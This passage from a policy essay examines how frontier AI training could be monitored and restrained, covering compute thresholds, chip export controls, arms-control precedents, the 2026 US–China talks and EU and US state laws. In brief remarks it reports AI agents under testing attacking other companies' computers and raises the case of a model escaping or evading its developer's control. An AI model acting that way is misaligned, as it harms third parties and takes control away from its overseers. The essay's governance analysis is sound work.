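Other tools are designed to identify what a chip is doing. In cooperative data centres, outsiders can often distinguish AI training from weather forecasting, which Koonin claimed was impossible. Software that examines power use, network traffic and processor activity has recognised AI training there with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer that disguises its work.

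Software that identifies large training runs with 95% accuracy could still raise mostly false alarms if such runs are rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so more than four in five alarms would be false. Inspectors could still use the software to decide where to look first.

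Chips could provide stronger evidence by certifying their own work. The H100 already has a protected area that can do this for some tasks, but the versions Ansari reviewed do not cover jobs spread over many chips, which include every frontier training run. He cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so work that began in early 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and 2035. Governments can insist on such features because chipmaking is concentrated, but Ansari thinks this concentration could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view and 2036 on an optimistic one.

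Most of the tools available today suit a regulator dealing with companies in its own country. A treaty between rivals needs evidence that neither side can fake, and the best tools for providing it are mostly unfinished. Physical inspection is the main exception, so an early treaty would depend on inspectors visiting data centres.

Ansari's standard is that tampering with a chip should leave evidence for inspectors to find, as in nuclear inspection, but need not be impossible. A company trying to avoid a reporting rule would mostly attack the software, and existing protections can make that expensive. A state could open up individual chips in a laboratory but could hardly do so to thousands. Ansari worries more that a state could corrupt the design or the factory, which would affect every chip at once.

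The strongest controls would also be the hardest for countries to accept. A country that buys chips with a remote off-switch has to trust whoever controls the switch, which today would probably be the United States. Ansari suggests sharing control among several governments, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

He based his ratings on his own reading of public documents, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than those documents show. He also doesn't discuss who would support or oppose each tool. He advises legislators to fund the missing research before passing laws that depend on its success.

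### How quickly a compute threshold wears out

A developer can try to avoid a threshold by spreading its training over several places, using a large model to teach a smaller one, or doing more of the computing after training ends, though these methods have limits. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, but it is unclear whether anyone could train a frontier model that way.

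Computing thresholds also become less effective when nobody is trying to avoid them, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. If the computing required falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes log(*F*)/log(*r*) years to fall by a factor of *F*.

The draft treaty's ban begins at 10^24 FLOP, and the treaty requires no monitoring below 10^22 FLOP. A capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would reach the lower threshold once it needed a hundred times less compute. The table gives the time this would take at four rates of decline. The last column shows when the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink from 16 chips to one to give the same protection.

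| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years to a hundredfold fall | Years until the limit is one chip |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The 3× rate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied the main phase of training between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the 6× rate, but its results ranged from 1× to 50× depending on which family of models it used.

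The highest rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measured how quickly later developers could match a capability with less computing. It covered models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. The 60× figure depends on how much weight the author gave each level of capability, and taking the median instead gives 16×. The author forecast about 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2× and 200×.

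Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives 10× a year as a best guess, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. The hundredfold fall would take 6.6 years at the low end of that range and 1.2 years at the high end. The published estimates that the essay collected run from about 1.1× to 300× a year, which would mean 48 years or ten months, so anyone designing a threshold can only guess how many years it will last.

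*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the gains in training efficiency between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the move from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older network at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If much of the progress depends on scale, a cap on training would also slow the fall in compute requirements, and the threshold would last longer than the table suggests. The evidence is thin, however, because the paper extrapolates from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger.

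Better data could have the opposite effect. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained using a larger one, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the computing used to train BERT. Under a cap, developers could still use existing large models to train small ones, so the threshold might keep weakening even if nobody trained a larger model.

All these rates come from years when companies were rapidly enlarging their training runs and research was legal. A treaty would change both conditions, so past trends alone are not enough to predict how long it would last. But the figures explain why Scher and colleagues think a treaty needs to restrict research. A regulator can keep lowering a threshold, but within a few years it might have to monitor single chips and then home computers, which Scher and colleagues reject as morally undesirable even if it were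 possible.

The delay in building better monitoring makes this worse. If on-chip counters take at least five and a half years to develop and spread, and the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would fall about 420-fold in that time.

### How far open-weight models lag

A group can gain a capability without training a model if it can download one that already has it. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months.

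The gap may be wider in practice than public tests show. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

On any of these figures, a government that first sees a dangerous ability in a closed model may have well under a year before people can download something similar. The hundredfold fall in training costs would take more than a year, even at 60× a year. Open release could therefore defeat a restraint regime before cheaper training does.

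The lag depends on what companies choose to do, and governments could change it. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to limiting the release of open models. But a law would have to apply in every country with a capable developer and take effect before a model is released.

### What chip export controls show

Feasibility studies can show how governments could restrict AI training, but not whether they will. The closest practical test is the US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which began in October 2022 and became stricter a year later. They rely on the same concentrated supply chain as the proposed treaties would, but they are meant to hold back a rival rather than American companies.

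Ansari cites an assessment that the controls mostly curbed the spread of the best chips and that there was fairly little smuggling. But the controls include no way to check where a chip goes after it is sold. They may also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and experts disagree about how far behind that industry is. If China catches up, the United States loses much of the power that the controls depend on.

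The American government has also chosen to relax its export controls on AI chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, more than eight times the 100,000 that the MIRI group associates with a cutting-edge model. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. The government was willing to give up much of its leverage even though the law let it refuse every sale.

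Enforcement has been slow even when officials suspected wrongdoing. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, over suspected smuggling. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026.

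Chinese developers could also avoid importing chips by renting them in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026, four years after the first controls. A treaty that monitored where chips were but not who used them would have the same gap.

Congress is now trying to tighten the system through the annual defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December 2026 that the last senator whose approval was needed had agreed to include three measures:

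- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, and their equivalents for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking or auditing advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would extend controls on chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies and then apply the rules to foreign companies. Firms such as ASML would need permission to service restricted machines in China, where an earlier version would have banned it.

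None of this was law when Eastland wrote. But the measures had survived the negotiations between the House and the Senate over the defence bill, when the White House typically lobbies for final changes, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's bill. China also objects, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its protest in July, when the measures first moved into the bill.

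The tracking requirement could turn out weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which may differ from the final text. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating items off the site first.

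Companies' claims about whether tracking is feasible can also change under political pressure. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, when Congress was close to requiring it, Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to install software that can report the location of Nvidia's chips. This suggests that the obstacle to tracking ordinary customers' chips was never mainly technical. It doesn't prove that tracking would work against a hostile state, since customers who install the software are cooperating.

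Much of the will to act in late 2026 came from rivalry with China and from a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive briefly lost his job, and little came from fear of what American companies might build. The burden would fall on Chinese developers and their suppliers, while OpenAI and Anthropic could keep training whatever they liked, perhaps with chips that would otherwise have gone to China.

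## Earlier technologies and the present talks between the United States and China

People who argue about AI often cite four earlier attempts by governments and scientists to restrain technologies they feared: nuclear weapons, biological weapons, recombinant DNA and ozone-depleting chemicals. The test of credibility applies to all four, and to the talks on AI that the United States and China began in September 2026.

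### Nuclear weapons

In March 1946 consultants to the US State Department wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the first detailed plan for controlling nuclear weapons. The group, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought that a ban policed only by inspectors would fail. Producing nuclear power and building nuclear bombs involve mostly the same early steps, so inspectors would have to guess at a country's motives. The group proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium mines and enrichment plants. Anyone else who opened such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the purpose.

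The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and that the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed destroying the bombs first and working out controls later. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway dates the Soviet crash programme to August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949.

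The Baruch Plan offered a good way to verify that countries were complying, but no way to make them willing to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk, and a treaty on AI would face the same dispute. China might ask American companies to stop training before it let inspectors in, while the United States would want the inspections first.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, required much less of the leading powers. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors count it, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. The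 agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so inspectors know roughly how much they are looking for.

A large gap in the system let Iraq run a secret weapons programme while accepting inspections at its declared sites. Outsiders uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997, the IAEA drew up stronger rules on access for states willing to accept them.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. In *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), the historian Francis Gavin describes how the United States also used alliances, threats and sanctions to keep other countries from building bombs. South Korea, for instance, depended on American troops and ratified the treaty in 1975 under American pressure.

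The most serious problem with using the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for AI is that it restrained states without the bomb, while the American and Soviet stockpiles grew until the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. The United States and China lead in AI, so a treaty between them would look more like the arms-control agreements in which the superpowers limited their own weapons. The superpowers did not cap missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite, until 1972, or agree to scrap a whole class of missiles under on-site inspection until 1987.

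### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Jonathan Tucker recounts in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002) that officials saw little military use for biological weapons in a country that already had nuclear ones, and worried that poorer states could acquire them cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins that have no peaceful justification, but it does not provide for inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

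The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially worked on vaccines and drugs. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes this history. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Fifteen years later, in 1994, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then a senior scientist had defected to Britain and President Yeltsin had admitted that the programme existed.

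The lack of inspection also misled people on the Soviet side. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured the former American sites in December 1991. Inspections could have removed that excuse for the Soviet programme years earlier.

The Biological Weapons Convention was clearly worded, but it failed because outsiders could not tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine factory, much as they struggle to tell training from ordinary use of a model. A frontier data centre is harder to hide, though, because it does not fit in an ordinary building as a weapons laboratory does. Governments spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system to repair the convention, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspectors would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence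 secrets.

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. A new technique let biologists move genes between species, and the scientists feared creating bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. Biologists appear to have respected the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier work needed sealed laboratories, or bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory.

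The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines in June 1976. Local committees reviewed experiments, and a university that broke the guidelines could lose its federal grants. The guidelines did not bind private companies, though companies generally said they would comply. Congress considered several bills to cover them but passed none. NIH began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, as the feared accidents did not happen.

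Almost everything in the recombinant DNA case favoured restraint. The scientists who had to stop understood the danger, the pause lasted about seven months, and hardly anyone was yet earning money from the technique. Academic biologists also needed grants, which gave NIH power over them. A frontier AI developer depends on revenue and private investment, and could lose its lead during a seven-month pause.

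Asilomar's success was also narrower than its reputation suggests. The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the scientists confined the discussion to laboratory hazards and left out military uses. Soviet biologists attended the meeting, and the Soviet weapons programme secretly adopted the techniques discussed there.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica thinned severely each spring. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. The treaty required rich countries to halve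 their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments required them to stop production by 1996.

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals and, from the early 1990s, a fund that paid to convert their factories. Members also agreed to stop trading these chemicals with non-members, so countries that refused to join would lose supplies and customers. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to sell the replacements. Every UN member state eventually ratified the protocol.

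States report their own production of banned gases, but atmospheric measurements provide a separate check. In 2018 the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China tightened enforcement and emissions fell again.

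The Montreal Protocol satisfies all five conditions better than the other three cases do, but AI differs from CFCs in several ways. Air samples can reveal violations of the protocol from hundreds of kilometres away, and AI has no equivalent test. Armed forces did not want CFCs for an advantage over a rival, as they do AI. Replacement chemicals also kept refrigerators cold, whereas a company that gave up training a more capable model would have only its older models to sell.

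### What these cases have in common with AI

| Case | Military value | Visibility | Who had to comply | Substitute | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Large plants, countable material | States | Protection by an ally; civilian nuclear power | 23 years from the first bombs to the treaty |
| Biological weapons | Low to the United States, high to the Soviet Union | Very low | States | Nuclear weapons | Soviet cheating lasted about 20 years |
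| Recombinant DNA | Largely ignored at the time | Low, but biologists published their work | Publicly funded laboratories | Weakened bacteria | Under two years to official rules |
| CFCs | Negligible | Gas detectable in the air | A small chemical industry, then its customers | Other chemicals | 13 years from the warning to the treaty |
| Frontier AI | High | Data centres visible, their work mostly not | A few companies in two rival states | Existing models | Unknown, perhaps only a few years |

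Frontier AI is easier to restrain than some of these technologies in one respect, because so few companies develop it. Of these technologies, only the weapons have similarly high military value. The leading powers either refused to limit those weapons, cheated on limits they had accepted, or limited themselves after decades of building them.

### Why lists of restrained technologies mislead

Grace's list of restrained technologies starts from cases in which restraint occurred, so it can show that restraint sometimes happens but not how often attempts succeed. Ten successes would be impressive if there had been fifteen attempts, but discouraging if there had been two hundred.

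People easily forget the agreements that failed. In 1899 governments agreed at The Hague not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, and in the First World War they bombed cities from airships and aeroplanes. In 1936 the naval powers agreed that a submarine must bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Germany, Britain and the United States all abandoned the rule in the Second World War.

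Some technologies are on the list of successes because few people wanted them, and others because nobody has detected the violations. A historian writing in early 1985 might well have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success and ozone protection as a failure, because the only ozone treaty then on offer contained no limits. The list may also omit some of the most complete successes, because ideas that researchers quietly drop leave few records.

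Fairer precedents for AI would be attempts by rival powers to give up something they expected to be valuable in war before either had much of it. The closest success may be the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against missiles. It worked partly because satellites could detect the large radars these defences needed. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

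### Designs borrowed from the nuclear regime

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, tries to carry the nuclear lessons over to AI with four institutions:

- National rules would require developers to notify the government of frontier training runs, then to assess the risks, and perhaps eventually to get permission. Auditors would receive reports on how large data centres use their chips.
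- An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would harmonise these national rules, monitor compliance and help to share AI's benefits.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let only states with certified rules import the most advanced chips.
- The United States and its allies would carry out frontier training together in a public–private project.

The reward for joining is access to chips instead of civilian nuclear power. Belfield thinks chip access gives more leverage than nuclear power does. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

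The plan addresses dependence well for a country that has to import chips, but less well for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States controls much of the supply, so only its own government could make American companies comply. China is already subject to export controls and is building its own chip industry, so an offer of imports is worth less to it each year. Belfield also leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the joint project.

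The institutions may also come too late. Belfield expects them to take years or decades, but thinks that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4. The "first steps" he builds on included Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. He concedes that his scenarios would be much less attractive if better algorithms or training spread over many sites meant that capable models no longer needed large clusters.

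ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes starting with a twenty-year moratorium on the most powerful models. During that time, a treaty would also ban AI systems that improve other AI systems and require licences above certain sizes. Each country would have a regulator independent enough of politicians to stop training runs, revoke licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies.

China's political system has no obvious place for such a regulator. In November 2020 Chinese authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. Officials can evidently stop a powerful company when the leadership approves. A treaty partner would need confidence that they would also stop a company the leadership wanted to continue.

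Local government is another weak point. Officials in Chinese provinces gain from investment and growth, and an AI laboratory brings both. During the national campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local authorities in Hebei and Shandong, both later implicated in the CFC-11 case, under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. A company might also avoid the licences by training several models below the size limit and merging them, and its internal compliance committee might not object.

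A treaty could require regulators to be competent and to give outsiders access, rather than to be independent of their government. China's nuclear regulators are part of a Party-led government, yet international inspectors visit some of its civilian plants. Even with such a treaty, China might not keep its promise once it no longer needs foreign chips. The United States is already close to not needing them, so the same problem applies there.

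The London think tank Chatham House thinks enforceable agreements are politically unworkable for both countries at present. In its view, Washington has no incentive to accept internationally what it could impose at home, and Beijing cannot let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training processes. It expects durable governance to emerge, if at all, from a crisis that makes inaction worse than coordination. History only partly supports this. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme led to stronger inspections, but governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

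### The talks of 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to far less than any of these designs involve. The two countries held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, at the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

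Each government published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November", while China's State Council described an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that the White House also claimed the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, used only the term AI.

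The different aims the leaders expressed matter more than the wording. Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control.

Neither version gives much detail about the incident channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, noted that the announcement did not give a starting date, define an incident or specify what information the two sides would share. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that for the channel to work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to assign technical staff and agree on when to notify each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent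 that broke into computer systems in either country.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the promised November exchange took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said on 10 November that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met on 19 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, then gave 27 November as the date of the next formal round. Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still described the round as due that month. By early December, neither government seemed to have announced a result.

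After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent claimed there was agreement on military AI, saying both presidents wanted a human involved in every major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no specific military limits. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* recalled that Xi and President Biden had reached a similar understanding in November 2024, but only on the use of nuclear weapons.

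Trump's position is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he said after Shenzhen that both leaders want regulations, but he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the United Nations Security Council on the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reported. The briefing does not oblige any state to act. The council can bind every state, as it did in 2004 when it ordered all governments to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by terrorists and other private groups. But the United States and China can each veto any resolution, a power that Baruch wanted to remove in 1946.

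### How the talks compare with past successes

The Montreal Protocol named the chemicals it covered, set quantities and dates, penalised countries that stayed out, and paid poorer members to comply. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came with declarations, inspectors and a reward. Even the Biological Weapons Convention, which failed, contained a written ban. The 2026 announcements do not limit the training, release or use of any model, so inspectors would have nothing to check yet.

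A better precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It limited no weapons either. Less than two months later the two governments signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and five years later they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This sequence shows that rivals can start with communication and move on to limits, although the hotline did not cause those treaties. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the United States and China need a habit of talking before an emergency.

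The AI channel could add a little to what the two governments know, provided that each first makes its companies report incidents. It gives neither government new legal power over developers. Each country controls supplies the other needs, such as American chips and Chinese minerals, but both have used that control mainly in disputes over trade and technological leadership. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

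The dialogue also depends on the trade talks that produced it. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and in late November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December. If they let the truce lapse, Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, will have to set up the incident channel during a tariff dispute.

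## Laws on frontier AI and the obstacles to stronger ones

The talks between the United States and China impose no obligations on companies, so for now developers are bound by the laws of the places where they operate and sell. The European Union has the strongest laws. US state laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, and Congress has not passed any of the several bills that would let an official stop a model.

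### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that mark or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce its risks, secure its weights and report serious incidents.

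The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91 and, if the documents are insufficient, evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Article 93 lets it ask the developer to reduce a risk, and also provides for market restrictions and recalls. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million limit therefore applies only to companies with a yearly turnover below €500 million.

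These powers cover the release and use of models but barely cover training. The Commission may learn of a large training run while it is still under way, but the act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. This exemption came into question in 2026, when agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing attacked other companies' computers. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. Some lawyers think the act covers only models already on the market, so a developer could challenge the official's reading in court. Even if the official is right, the Commission could not apply the rules to a model in testing until it had escaped.

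So far the Commission has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two sets. One set covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

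On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier also warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, it had not publicly linked this power to specific incidents before. The Commission does not seem to have fined a developer or restricted a model by early December, but four months is a short time for a new regulator, so this is weak evidence about whether it ever will.

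### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The act therefore applies to release and some internal use, but only through disclosure, and it gives no official the power to stop a training run.

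A company must follow the framework it publishes. If the framework promises to hold back a dangerous model and the company releases it anyway, the attorney general can sue. But the company writes the framework, and it can weaken the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The final law resembles California's but gives companies less time to report an incident, at 72 hours.

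Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The audits cover a company's practices during training as well as at release, but an auditor who finds a problem cannot halt either.

Two California bills carried over into the 2026 session also concern who checks AI companies. In its original form, SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify models, and certification would give developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. In these versions, neither bill would give the state power over the training or release of models.

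### What breaking the law would cost

California's largest fine is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The money itself would hardly matter to such a company, but a fine could hurt it if customers and investors reacted to evidence that it had lied about safety.

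The EU's 3% fine is about eleven days' revenue, or $600 million for the same developer. It is also the act's penalty for refusing a recall, which the act words as a "request". If the developer earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe and lost all of it by withdrawing its models, obeying would cost $4 billion a year. Defiance would be cheaper on paper unless the Commission fined it repeatedly. In practice, few large companies would want an open fight with the EU, and a developer could limit the loss by selling an older model instead.

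Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine. The EU's data-protection law allows fines of up to 4% of a company's yearly revenue. In 2023, five years after the law took effect, Ireland's regulator fined Meta a record €1.2 billion, roughly 1% of the company's yearly revenue.

### Federal bills that would let officials stop a model

Perez found no American AI law that lets a regulator halt even a running system. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model above 10^26 FLOP if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill as H.R. 9925. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, such as a model helping to build a weapon or evading its developer's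 control.

The secretary could first issue an order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and it could be renewed if the danger continued. No court could suspend the first order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. This would largely prevent the kind of court delay that defeated the regulator in the invented case.

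To limit evasion, an order would also cover later versions of the model and, unless it said otherwise, new models that the developer trained largely on the old one's outputs. It would bind affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped the developer break it. The secretary would have to state what would end the order. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

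Halting a training run early would still be difficult. The bill defines a frontier model as one that has already used more than 10^26 FLOP and that someone has made available or used in commerce. A developer could argue that a half-trained model meets neither condition. A court might reject that argument because the bill also covers companies that have only "initiated" such training, but the secretary would still have to show that the danger from an unfinished model was imminent.

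A less noticeable weakness is that officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, matching a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take a tenth of that in just over two years. Developers could then train equally dangerous models that the law doesn't cover, and only Congress could extend it to them.

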